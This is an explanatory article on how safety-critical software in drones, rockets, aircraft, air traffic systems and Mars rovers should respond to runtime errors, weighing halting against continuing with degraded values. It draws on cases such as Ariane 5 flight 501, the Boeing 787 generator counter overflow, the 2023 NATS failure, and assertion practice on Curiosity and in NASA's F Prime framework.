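# Runtime errors in safety-critical and autonomous systems: when software should stop and when it should continue with degraded values

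## What stopping and continuing mean when software meets an error

A runtime error is a problem that occurs while a program is running, such as a division by zero, a number too large for the memory set aside for it, or a loop that never ends. On a desktop computer, the program usually closes and the user loses some work. Software that controls a rocket, an aircraft, a planetary rover or a driverless car repeats a cycle, often many times a second, in which it reads sensors, computes where the vehicle is and sends commands to engines, brakes or control surfaces. The vehicle keeps moving when one cycle goes wrong, so engineers have to decide in advance what the computer will do next.

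When software meets an error, it can stop, restart, hand control to something simpler, or continue with a degraded value. A degraded value is a substitute for the proper result, such as the last good reading, a limit value or an estimate.

### A drone 40 metres up

A hypothetical delivery drone hovers 40 metres above a garden. A laser rangefinder under the drone measures the distance to the ground and sends it to the flight computer as a whole number of centimetres, from 0 to 65,535, where 65,535 is a code for "no echo". The height software copies each reading into a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. The programmer thought this was enough because the drone never flies above 120 metres (12,000 centimetres), but forgot about the code. After months of flights without trouble, the drone drifts over a pond, the water reflects the beam away from the sensor, and the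 rangefinder sends the no-echo code.

Some programming languages check that the number fits and report an error if it does not. Others copy the sixteen bits unchanged, so 65,535 in an unsigned slot becomes −1 in a signed one. In that case, the recorded height is one centimetre below ground. The landing routine switches the motors off at any height under 5 centimetres, so the drone falls into the pond.

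*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) names the parts of such a chain. The fault is the defect, here the missing test for the code, which lay dormant until the first lost echo. The error is the wrong internal state that the fault causes, here the −1 in memory. The failure is the wrong behaviour visible from outside, here the motors stopping in mid-air. An error does not always become a failure. If a fresh echo overwrites the −1 before the landing routine reads it, the drone's behaviour does not change.

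Amazon lost two drones in much this way on 16 December 2024. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes how one MK30 drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above a test range in Oregon, and a second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. Readings from lidar, a laser ranging sensor, had falsely indicated a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the accident record of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Bloomberg reported that rain had confused the sensors, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. In both accounts, the software continued with a wrong height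 and cut power as it should after a landing.

### How a computer detects an error

An exception is a signal from the processor or the program that an operation could not finish normally. Engineers often call an exception raised by the processor a trap. For example, when a program tries to read memory that does not exist, the processor suspends the program and jumps to code called a handler, whose address it already holds. Similarly, when a program raises an exception itself, control passes from the current routine to the nearest handler among the routines that called it. If there is no handler, the program ends.

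An assertion is a check in the code for a condition that should always hold unless software or hardware is faulty. The drone's programmer might assert that height lies between −2 and 150 metres, allowing for a landing spot a little lower than the take-off point. The −1 centimetre reading would pass this check. To catch it, the programmer could assert that height never changes by more than a metre between readings a twentieth of a second apart.

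A watchdog is a timer that resets the computer unless the software restarts the timer before it runs out. It is meant for hangs, in which a program is stuck and raises no exception. It would not catch the −1, because a program that computes a wrong height on time also restarts the timer on time. OpenMV's *The watchdog*, documentation for a small programmable camera, explains that leaving ordinary exceptions to the watchdog as well means waiting out the full timeout, then rebooting and losing whatever the program held in memory.

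### Four responses to the same exception

Suppose from here on that the language does check, so the computer raises an exception at 40 metres.

If the program terminates while the drone is 40 metres up, the motor controllers receive no commands and the propellers stop. Ignoring air resistance, the drone hits the ground √(2 × 40 / 9.8) ≈ 2.9 seconds later at about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres an hour. If the program terminates on the launch pad, the drone stays parked and the only result is an error message.

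A drone that restarts its software in flight falls while the computer boots, though it may recover. During t seconds without thrust it drops ½gt², where g is the acceleration of gravity. If full thrust is twice the drone's weight, it falls the same distance again while braking, so it loses gt² of height in total. From 40 metres up, the computer has √(40 / 9.8) ≈ 2.0 seconds to boot. The real limit is shorter, because this calculation assumes that the drone stays level and that the restarted program has a correct estimate of its tilt straight away. ArduPilot's *Independent Watchdog and Crash Dump*, documentation for a widely used open-source autopilot, says that a watchdog reset in flight "may or may not save the vehicle". In *Novice : Software crash handling in PX4*, a forum thread about another open-source autopilot, one respondent says that PX4 boots again after a crash but doubts that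 its old code for rebooting in flight still works. Even a quick boot doesn't help the invented drone if it is still over the pond, because the next reading is 65,535 again.

A backup helps if it does not repeat the same calculation. A second, simpler controller could ignore the rangefinder, keep the drone level, and use air pressure alone to control a descent at one metre per second, reaching the ground in about 40 seconds. According to the same thread, PX4 offers a cruder backup, in which a separate output board can send preset motor values when the main computer stops communicating. Preset values might keep an aeroplane gliding, but a multi-rotor drone needs constant correction to stay upright.

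The last option is to substitute a value. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in a textbook chapter on fault tolerance, mention real-time programs that fill in missing data by interpolation or repetition. The drone's handler could repeat the last good height, 40 metres. This is nearly correct while the drone hovers. Once the drone starts descending at 2 metres per second, the value is wrong by 2 metres after one second and by 40 metres at touchdown, so the software keeps commanding a descent after the drone has reached the lawn.

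### Safe states and the "fail-" words

A safe state is a condition that a system can stay in without causing harm until someone can repair or rescue it. Having its motors off is a safe state for a drone only on the ground, so a drone at 40 metres has to keep flying to reach a safe state. A spacecraft's equivalent is safe mode, in which it maintains power, temperature and radio contact while it waits for instructions from the ground. An automated car that cannot finish its trip tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop.

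A fail-safe system enters a safe state after a failure, while a fail-operational system keeps performing its function. If a delivery drone's rangefinder fails, a fail-safe drone lands, and a fail-operational drone still delivers the parcel. Usage varies a little. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor.

Fail-stop is a narrower idea that usually describes a computer or part of one. A fail-stop unit stops detectably instead of giving wrong output. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, required the processor to halt before the effects of an internal failure become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* lists two more properties: other processors can detect the halt, and part of the halted processor's storage survives for them to read. Without the first, a flight computer might halt unnoticed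 while the motors kept running on its last command. These properties don't make the vehicle safe, and the program that terminated at 40 metres could have had all of them.

### Why a second computer may not help

Random faults, such as a cracked solder joint or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, affect one unit by chance. Systematic faults are design errors, present in every copy. Duplicate computers protect very well against random faults, but they offer almost no protection against systematic ones if they run the same program on the same inputs.

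Suppose a flight computer breaks down once in 10,000 flight hours. If two of them break down independently, both will do so in the same hour about once in 100 million hours (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). But if one breakdown in twenty comes from a cause that both computers share, such as the missing test for 65,535, the chance of losing both in a given hour is at least 0.05 × 10⁻⁴, or 5 in a million, which is 500 times higher. Adding a third identical computer barely changes that figure.

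Drawing on experience at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, Gray wrote in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985) that two copies executing the same instructions in lockstep "will fail in exactly the same way" on a programming bug. Both guidance units of the first Ariane 5 rocket failed on the same bug in 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) described the programme's culture as one "of only addressing random hardware failures".

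Shutting down can protect a component while endangering the system that depends on it, and extra copies of the component don't help if the same fault shuts them all down at once. In a 2015 airworthiness directive, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its alternating current after 248 days of continuous power, because a software counter would send its generator control units into failsafe mode simultaneously. Shutting down may well protect a generator, but an aircraft in flight needs the electricity. The software probably used a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.6 days. IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Aircraft Power* quotes the FAA as saying that all four units would shut down at once, "regardless of flight phase", and credits Boeing with finding the problem. The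 first remedy was to switch the power off at intervals. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced it with new software.

Protection against systematic faults comes from using different kinds of sensors. Amazon's earlier drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs that push in on contact with the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a lidar error alone could not have confirmed a landing while both prongs were still extended. The newer MK30 has no squat switches. According to Claims Journal, Amazon disputes that the switches would have prevented the crashes and says it found other ways to replicate their function.

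However, identical copies can survive a design error if they don't run in lockstep. Gray examined error logs from several dozen systems whose print-queue software worked in pairs. When one process detected a fault and stopped, its partner retried the operation. Only one of 132 software faults recurred on the retry. Gray attributes this to months of use, which weed out the bugs that always occur and leave those that depend on rare timing or a temporary shortage of resources. But print queues can tolerate a delay, and a drone with no test for the code 65,535 will hit the same bug every time that code arrives.

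### What speaks for each side

One reason to stop is that errors spread. Within a fraction of a second, a wrong height enters the drone's estimate of vertical speed, and from there the motor commands. Stopping at the first sign of an error keeps the bad number from reaching the motors or anything else that can do damage. Gray recommends "fail-fast" software modules (self-contained parts of a program), which routinely check inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures, and which signal a failure and stop on any error. Another reason is that an exception no one foresaw means the program is in a state its designers did not understand, so other things may be wrong too, and replacing one number will not fix them.

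Stopping also exposes the defect. If a program halts at the line where 65,535 did not fit, the programmer knows nearly everything about the error. If it instead repeats the last height without reporting the error, the missing test may go unnoticed for years. ArduPilot, for example, tries to save the processor's state to a file after a serious processor fault, and recent versions then won't arm the motors for another flight until someone clears the file or overrides the check.

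The argument for continuing is that some functions cannot be interrupted, even briefly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, holds that no response is universally safe, because an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, the European Space Agency's summary of the Ariane findings, tells designers not to let any sensor stop sending "best-effort data". Many errors are also harmless. If the drone's software divides by zero while estimating the battery percentage for the customer's phone, continuing would only leave that figure blank, but a rule that halts the computer on every exception would make the drone crash.

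The case for stopping depends on something else being able to take over in time. Gray concedes that fail-fast modules alone might seem to give a system whose parts "are stopping all the time"; the scheme works because a spare is ready within milliseconds. The case for continuing depends on the substitute value staying close enough to the truth for as long as the vehicle needs it. The drone over the pond has no identical spare worth having, but it has a barometer and a last reading that is good for a few seconds of hovering.

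### The level at which something stops

The choice looks starker than it is, because designers make it separately at several levels.

| Level | Stopping | Continuing | The drone over the pond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Discard the result and raise an exception | Return a substitute | Discards 65,535 |
| Module | End the process or switch off the sensor | Keep supplying data, with a warning attached | Rangefinder module reports "no valid height" |
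| Computer | Halt or reset the processor | Keep the other modules running | Keeps the drone level and takes height from the barometer |
| Vehicle | Land, pull over or wait for help | Go on with the trip, perhaps more slowly | Gives up the delivery and lands on dry ground |

In this version, stopping the calculation and the rangefinder module allows the computer to continue, so the vehicle can stop in a sensible place. This is possible because, as Avižienis and colleagues define the terms, a failed component's wrong or missing output is still only an error inside the larger system, which fails only if the error reaches its own boundary. A barrier at any level between the component and that boundary can keep the error from reaching it.

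Amazon's MK30 drone has a response of this kind at the top level. According to FLYING, it can make a "safe contingent landing" in bad weather, near obstacles or, rarely, after several system failures. It changes from forward to vertical flight and scans for a clear spot. In Oregon, the height error went undetected, so nothing triggered this landing. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence on detection across research on driverless vehicles. Most methods for internal faults switch to a fallback only after the system has detected or reliably inferred the fault, and the most automated vehicles have no human driver to catch what the detectors miss.

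The available time also limits the choice of level. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* requires local protection to detect a hazard and respond before it becomes unrecoverable. For the drone at 40 metres, resetting the whole computer has to take less than about 2 seconds. Discarding one reading and switching to the barometer can happen within a single control cycle, with the propellers still turning.

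## Deciding whether stopping is safe for each function and phase

Stopping can be harmless for one function of a vehicle and fatal for another, and the answer for a single function may change at lift-off or touchdown. Engineers can work it out by asking four questions about each function in each phase of a trip:

1. Can the vehicle reach a safe state right now without this function?
2. If not, how long after losing the function does harm follow?
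3. Can a backup take over within that time?
4. Could the fault that stopped the function stop the backup too?

If a safe state is within reach, stopping is safe and the other questions only affect the cost. If there is none, stopping a unit is safe only when a backup is ready in time and does not share the fault. For the delivery drone, the answers might look like this:

| Function | Parked | Hovering at 40 metres |
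|---|---|---|
| Battery figure on the customer's phone | Stop | Stop |
| Camera that looks for obstacles | Stop | Stay in place while the camera software restarts |
| Height above ground | Stop and refuse to take off | Switch to the barometer within a few seconds |
| Tilt | Stop and refuse to take off | Keep computing, because the drone could tip over in under a second |

All four functions may run on the same computer, and a rule that halts it on any exception ignores these differences.

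### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket followed a rule of this kind and broke up on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's attitude (the direction it points in) and velocity. One unit was active and the other ran alongside it on standby, with identical hardware and software. The rocket's main computer used the active unit's data to steer by swivelling the nozzles of the main engine and the two boosters. If it detected that the active unit had failed, it switched to the standby unit.

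Before a launch, each unit must align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, which works only while the rocket stands still. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, this takes 45 minutes or more. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose designers wanted to be able to interrupt the last few seconds of a countdown and resume it without realigning. They therefore let the alignment code run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. Ariane 4 used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need it, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked. As a result, the code ran for about the first 40 seconds of flight, when its output was meaningless.

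One of those results was the horizontal bias, an indicator of alignment precision that depends on horizontal velocity. The code converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and 36.7 seconds after the main engine ignition command, the value exceeded that limit and the processor raised an exception.

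Engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of overflowing in a conversion. They protected four of them. Protection uses processing time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the unit's computer, so they left the other three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, which also helps explain why nobody tested the units on a simulated Ariane 5 flight.

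The overflow alone would not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification required the same response to every exception: report the failure on the data bus, store the circumstances in permanent memory and shut the processor down. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit reached the same conversion about 0.05 seconds later and also shut down, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the air tore off the boosters, and the self-destruct system fired as designed. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at 1.9 billion French francs (about 370 million dollars) and a year's delay.

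During the countdown, the same exception would probably have done no more than postpone the launch. In flight, the rocket had no safe state to enter, and it began to disintegrate a little over 2 seconds after the second unit stopped. Restarting a unit was not feasible because attitude is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown. The standby unit was ready in time but had the same fault.

### Would continuing have saved the flight?

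The Board thought the units could have kept sending their best estimates of attitude, as its recommendation on best-effort data (R3) requires. It said the shutdown switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment".

The Board was very probably right about this error. The gyroscopes and accelerometers were working. The alignment code had run for 40 seconds after lift-off on Ariane 4 rockets with the same type of unit, and its meaningless results had done no harm. A handler could have replaced the horizontal bias with the largest value that fits, or ended the alignment code. Replacing the value would have been cruder, but it would have been needed for only about ten seconds, because the code was due to finish 47 seconds after ignition.

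This assumes that nothing important used the horizontal bias in flight. Le Lann writes that the units sent it to the main computer, which used it to determine the commands to the nozzles. If so, a capped value might have steered the rocket off course. But the Board describes the horizontal bias as an internal result of the alignment code, which served no purpose after lift-off. The Board's description is more reliable, because the Board had examined the software and the memory of both recovered units, whereas Le Lann worked from the Board's published report. Still, nobody seems to have tested what would have happened if the processor had continued. The Board reports simulations that reproduced the failure, but none of that case.

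R3 is harder to defend as a general rule. Suppose that a gyroscope in the active unit breaks and the unit continues to send its best estimate, which drifts further from the true value every second. If the estimate arrives without a warning, nothing triggers the main computer to switch to the healthy standby. The Board itself accepted that a backup can "quite rationally" deal with random hardware failures.

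Recommendation R6 suits the accident better. Under it, designers would confine exceptions to tasks (separately scheduled parts of a program) where technically feasible, and devise backup capabilities. On flight 501, confining the exception would have stopped the alignment task and left the attitude calculation running. An even simpler recommendation, R1, is to switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and to run only the software the flight needs.

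### Le Lann's diagnosis

The Board attributed the loss to specification and design errors in the inertial reference system's software. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argued that the programmers had correctly implemented the specification. He wrote that a rocket's sideways speed is a matter of physics, so the people who specify the whole system have to supply the range of possible values. If a chip had done the conversion with the same 16 bits, the flight would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have called the cause a hardware design error.

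He placed the real faults in three earlier stages. When engineers captured the requirements, they did not record that alignment had to end at lift-off. When they designed the system, they duplicated a unit without proving that one fault could not stop both copies. When they set data sizes, they gave the horizontal bias too small a range.

Le Lann also criticised the number of units. A system needs f + 1 units to survive f failures if a failed unit always goes silent, because one working unit is then left. If a failed unit may send wrong values, the system needs at least 2f + 1, so that the good units can outvote the bad ones. Surviving one failure therefore takes two units in the first case and at least three in the second. Ariane's designers provided two, assuming without saying so that a failed unit would go silent, but the unit that failed sent diagnostic data.

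Le Lann acknowledged that three identical units would not have saved flight 501, because all three would have stopped. In his view, designers who use identical units have to prove that no design fault can stop them all. If they can't, they should use units of different design, which a later section covers.

Le Lann's diagnosis is closer to the Board's than he made it sound. He accused the Board of overlooking the weakness of identical units, but it did warn in its report that losing a software function is hazardous "because the same software runs in both SRI units" (SRI is the French abbreviation for the inertial reference system). The Board also blamed the shutdown rule, the tests and the reviews. Le Lann usefully adds that a programmer told to halt on any exception cannot know whether a backup exists or what it shares with the first unit, so someone responsible for the whole vehicle has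 to establish both before writing the instruction.

### Halting against continuing in numbers

A rough calculation can help when a vehicle has two identical units and cannot reach a safe state. All the numbers here are invented.

Let s be the share of exceptions that come from design errors common to both units. If a unit halts on one of these, the other halts too and the vehicle is lost. The remaining exceptions come from faults in one unit only, so the backup takes over. Let r be the chance of losing the vehicle even after a good handover, and c the chance of losing it if the unit continues after an exception. Then:

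- chance of loss when halting = s + (1 − s)r
- chance of loss when continuing = c

Halting is better if s is smaller than (c − r) ÷ (1 − r). With r = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.09 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.091. So even though continuing is ten times as dangerous as a good handover, halting is better only if shared design errors cause fewer than about 9% of exceptions.

New software can easily exceed that. Suppose that a hardware fault raises an exception on one flight in 10,000, and that a shared design error does so on one flight in 1,000. Then s is 10 ÷ 11, or 91%. For s to fall to 9%, shared design errors would have to raise exceptions on no more than one flight in 100,000. A long record of successful flights might justify assuming a rate that low, but only for flights of the same kind. Ariane 4's record was little evidence of how the software would behave on Ariane 5, which gained horizontal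 velocity five times as fast.

A unit can also follow a mixed policy, halting if the other unit is still working and continuing if it is the last. The chance of loss is then sc + (1 − s)r, which is never higher than under either simple policy as long as continuing is at least as risky as a good handover.

| Share of shared design errors (s) | Vehicles lost per 1,000 exceptions: always halt | Always continue | Halt unless it is the last unit |
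|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 11 |
| 5% | 60 | 100 | 15 |
| 9% | 99 | 100 | 18 |
| 20% | 208 | 100 | 28 |
| 91% | 911 | 100 | 92 |

Under this policy, the standby unit on flight 501 would have halted. The active unit would have continued only if it had detected that shutdown within about 0.05 seconds. If both units had overflowed at the same instant, each might have treated the other as healthy and halted. The main computer could prevent this by permitting only one unit to halt at a time.

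The calculation has two weak points. First, it treats c as one number, although continuing with a broken gyroscope is much riskier than continuing after an unused variable overflows, which carries almost no risk. If c rises to 0.5, halting is better up to a share of about 49%. An engineer would therefore want a separate c for each function, or at least for each kind of exception. Second, the calculation assumes that a shared design error always stops both units. Gray's print-queue software survived nearly all of its design errors because the second process did not repeat the exact timing of the first. The formula should count such errors with the one-unit faults.

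Real figures for s are hard to find. NASA (2026) lists common-cause software defects among the dominant software hazards across its programmes but gives no rate that would fit the formula. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* classifies 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, but it covers only software incidents, so it cannot give the ratio of software to hardware exceptions. A bulletin on the same data, NASA (2023), reports that software was much more likely to produce wrong output than no output. So even a good policy for exceptions may never be triggered in many software failures.

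### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

In 2023, two identical units again stopped on the same input, this time in a NATS system in Hampshire. NATS controls en-route air traffic over the UK, and the system converts flight plans from the European network into a form NATS controllers can use. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by an independent panel set up by the aviation regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), traces the failure to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

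For each plan, the software looked for the point where the route entered UK airspace, then the point where it left. The European network had added extra waypoints to the airline's plan, and the software accepted an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it. It rejected two candidates. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The software accepted it because the original plan contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered. The software raised a critical exception, disconnected itself from the controllers' system and went into maintenance mode. The backup received the same plan and did the same, and the whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

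Stopping was safe here because controllers could work without the system for a while and then reduce traffic. They had stored data for the next four hours of flights, and staff could enter plans by hand, though only about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 in a busy period. The stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. After about two and a half hours, restrictions limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 the limit was 30. Aircraft already in the air could not wait for a departure slot, so staff prioritised updating the data for those flights. NATS checked radar data and safety reports for the day and found no flight safety events caused by the failure.

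Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03. By then the disruption had spread to airlines and airports. It affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days, and the panel estimated the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

NATS defended the decision to stop. It argued that the software could not tell whether one plan was faulty or many, so processing the next plan might have sent more false data to controllers. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, added that the system must not lose any message, because later messages amend earlier ones. The panel was not persuaded and concluded that the design should have quarantined the plan or handled it similarly.

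A test in June 2024 strengthened the panel's case. NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software had a separate check that would have flagged the route as nonsensical and sent the plan to staff for manual processing, while the system continued with the others. The supplier had rewritten the software in 2021 without the check, which NATS had not known existed.

Quarantine also answers most of the objections. The software passes the faulty plan to a person, so no plan is lost, although staff would have to hold back later amendments to the same flight. The software can also count faulty plans and stop if several fail within a few minutes. NATS had seven terminals for manual entry, so at a combined rate of 60 plans an hour, each plan took one person about seven minutes.

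The panel also noted that the CAA had not audited the changes to this software, largely because they seemed minor and a failure seemed unlikely to endanger anyone. That judgement was correct, but it meant that a system able to halt much of the UK's air traffic received less scrutiny. The panel recommended that the CAA also consider lost airspace capacity when choosing which systems to audit.

### Boeing 787 generator control units

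In the UK failure, controllers could continue safely by reducing traffic. A Boeing 787 that loses all its alternating current has such an option only on the ground. The counter overflow in its generator control units, described earlier, could cause that loss after 248 days of continuous power. The FAA's 2015 directive doesn't give the counter's size or tick length, so its design has to be inferred. A signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second fits the 248 days, whereas an unsigned one would last 497 days and a signed count of milliseconds just under 25.

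All four main units had the same fault, but they would stop together only if they had started together. If a mechanic had switched them on a day apart, they would have reached the limit a day apart, and the aircraft would have lost one generator at a time. Staggering the starts would not have helped Ariane 5 or the flight-plan system, where both units received the input that triggered the failure.

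Boeing discovered the overflow in a laboratory test. The FAA considered the danger serious enough to issue its directive without the usual period for public comment. Operators had to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, at a cost of about $85 in labour each time. An aircraft that missed one shutdown would have reached 240 days by the next, still eight days short of the overflow. Until new software was ready, operators avoided a loss of power in flight by switching the power off on the ground. In 2018 the FAA gave them 12 months to install that software in all six of the aircraft's generator control units.

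## Choosing which internal checks stay on in flight

The overflow on Ariane 5 raised an exception because the processor could detect that the number did not fit. Processors cannot detect many other wrong values. On a drone with four motors, a command for motor 7 contains a valid integer, and the computer will act on it unless a programmer has written a check. Large programs contain thousands of these checks. They help to find bugs during testing, and engineers must decide before flight whether to leave them on.

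### Expected errors and broken assumptions

Programmers can sort the checks by asking whether a condition could arise while all the software and hardware is working as designed. Radio links lose packets, sensors return noisy readings, and a rangefinder over a pond receives no echo. These are expected errors, which ordinary code should handle and report:

```cpp
// A lost echo is normal over water, so handle it and report it.
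bool readHeight(U16 raw, I32& heightCm) {
    if (raw == NO_ECHO) {
        reportEvent(RANGEFINDER_NO_ECHO);
        return false;      // the caller uses the barometer instead
    }
    heightCm = raw;
    return true;
}
```

A correct program on healthy hardware never asks for motor 7, so that check should be an assertion:

```cpp
// Valid motors: 0 to 3. Any other number means a bug or corrupted memory.
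void setMotor(U32 motor, F32 thrust) {
    FW_ASSERT(motor < 4, motor);
    thrustCommand[motor] = thrust;
}
```

Without the assertion, the last line would write the thrust past the end of the list in memory, perhaps overwriting the drone's tilt estimate. NASA's *Asserts in F* documents `FW_ASSERT`, the assertion command in F Prime, an open-source flight software framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

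Putting a condition in the wrong group can cause false alarms. If the programmer had asserted that an echo always returns, the drone would treat the missing echo over every pond as a software bug. The assertion suggested earlier, that the drone's height never changes by more than a metre between readings, has the same weakness. When the drone drifts over a shed, the distance to the surface below can drop by 2.5 metres in one step, although nothing is broken. An ordinary check that compares the reading with the barometer would be better.

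Whether some checks should stay on depends on the mission. NASA's F Prime framework normally treats a command as corrupted if it contains more bytes than its arguments need. But some systems pad their commands with extra bytes, which would trigger the check every time. A project can therefore switch the check off in the settings file, *FpConfig.h*, but F Prime will then miss commands that really are too long.

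### Assertions on the Curiosity rover

JPL required assertions in the flight software for Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in August 2012. At first, every function longer than ten lines had to contain at least one. JPL later replaced this rule with a minimum of two assertions per 100 lines, both for the software as a whole and for each module. The new rule lets programmers put several assertions in a risky function and none in a trivial one, though they could also meet it with checks that can never fail.

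The finished software reached an assertion density of 2.26%, or about one assertion every 44 lines. For comparison, Holzmann's *Software Safety*, a set of slides from JPL, cites a 2003 count of 250,000 assertions in the 25 million lines of Microsoft Office, which is 1%. Holzmann's own rules, which are stricter than Curiosity's, call for an average of two assertions per function and functions of no more than about 60 lines, which implies a density of at least 3.3%.

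On earlier missions, JPL disabled assertions after testing. It left them all on for Curiosity, where a failed assertion by default put the spacecraft into a predefined safe state so that engineers could look for the cause before resuming normal work. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide based on missions such as Voyager and Galileo, did not usually require automatic protection against design errors, to keep fault protection simple. An assertion that triggers a safe state provides some of that protection, so leaving assertions on also changed JPL's approach to design errors.

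An incident in 2013 shows why this suits a rover on the ground. On 16 March, Curiosity entered safe mode after a command file failed a size check. According to JPL's *New Curiosity 'Safe Mode' Status Expected to be Brief* (2013), engineers traced the mismatch to a bug that had appended an unrelated file. They could delete the file, and they expected science to resume within a few days. JPL does not call this check an assertion, but the response was similar, and it exposed a bug while causing only a short delay.

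JPL's *Curiosity Out of Safe Mode* traces an unexpected reset in November to a bug in existing software, which had earlier put an error into a catalogue file. No check caught the error before a newly installed version of the flight software processed the file, causing the reset. An assertion on the catalogue's contents might have revealed the problem when the bug first damaged the file.

### What a failed assertion does during landing

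A spacecraft descending to Mars has no safe state to enter, and Curiosity's signals took 14 minutes to reach Earth, so controllers could not have helped. No public JPL document seems to state what a failed assertion would have done during Curiosity's landing.

According to JPL's 1995 guide, the main purpose of fault protection outside critical events is to reach a safe state that the spacecraft can maintain for a reasonable period, typically two weeks. During a critical event, such as entering orbit around a planet, completing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety. JPL aims to keep fault responses enabled for the whole mission, but allows engineers to disable them during critical events so that a false alarm does less harm.

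Curiosity's designers could have followed this practice by having the software only log any assertion that failed during landing. They could also have let a failed assertion reset the main computer, because a second program on the backup computer was ready to take over the landing, as NASA Tech Briefs (2014) reported. Either choice would fit the published policy, which made the safe state only the default response.

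The policy works because the response is separate from the check. Benowitz (2014), in *The Curiosity Mars Rover's Fault Protection Engine*, reports that the rover's flight software has more than 1,000 monitors but only 39 responses. Engineers can therefore plan and test what each response does in each phase of the mission, which they could hardly do for thousands of individual assertions.

### From a failed assertion to a response in F Prime

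F Prime also separates the check from the response. In a typical flight system, a failed assertion leads to the following steps:

1. The condition in `FW_ASSERT` turns out to be false. The framework collects the file, the line number and up to six values chosen by the programmer, such as the invalid motor number.
2. The framework passes these to a hook, a routine that a project registers to replace the default behaviour. Flight systems can use a ready-made component for this. NASA's *Svc::AssertFatalAdapter Component* specifies that it must convert every failed assertion into a FATAL event, the most severe kind of event that F Prime reports.
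3. The event goes to the ground with the location and values, and a notification goes to the component that handles FATAL events.
4. The handler acts. On Unix systems it waits one second, so that the event can reach the ground, and then ends the program in a way that can save a copy of its memory for debugging. On VxWorks, a real-time operating system common on spacecraft, it suspends the thread that reported the event. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side.

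NASA's *Svc::FatalHandler Component* lets projects replace the standard handler, for example with one that resets the computer, and many will need to do so. On the drone at 40 metres, a one-second wait would use half of the roughly two seconds available for a restart.

Suspending only the thread where an assertion fails is close to the Ariane Board's recommendation to confine exceptions to tasks. But if that thread steers the vehicle, the vehicle loses steering even though the rest of the computer keeps running.

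### How execution can run on after a failed assertion

If a project registers no hook, F Prime prints a message and ends the program by default. Both of the framework's default versions end the program by calling `assert(false)`, a standard C and C++ check that always fails. However, the compiler removes every standard `assert` if the build defines `NDEBUG`, as many build tools do for release versions. The program then prints its message, if it has somewhere to print it, and continues with the next line of code.

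In the drone example, the check would correctly report motor 7, but the next line would still write the thrust outside the list. Testers who use a debug build without `NDEBUG` could easily miss this, because that build stops at the failed assertion as they expect. The release build that flies does not stop there.

An earlier version of NASA's *Assert.cpp* handled failed assertions worse in C than in C++. If a C assertion failed and no hook was set, the code composed a message but never printed it, and the program kept running. Current documentation describes one sequence for both C and C++.

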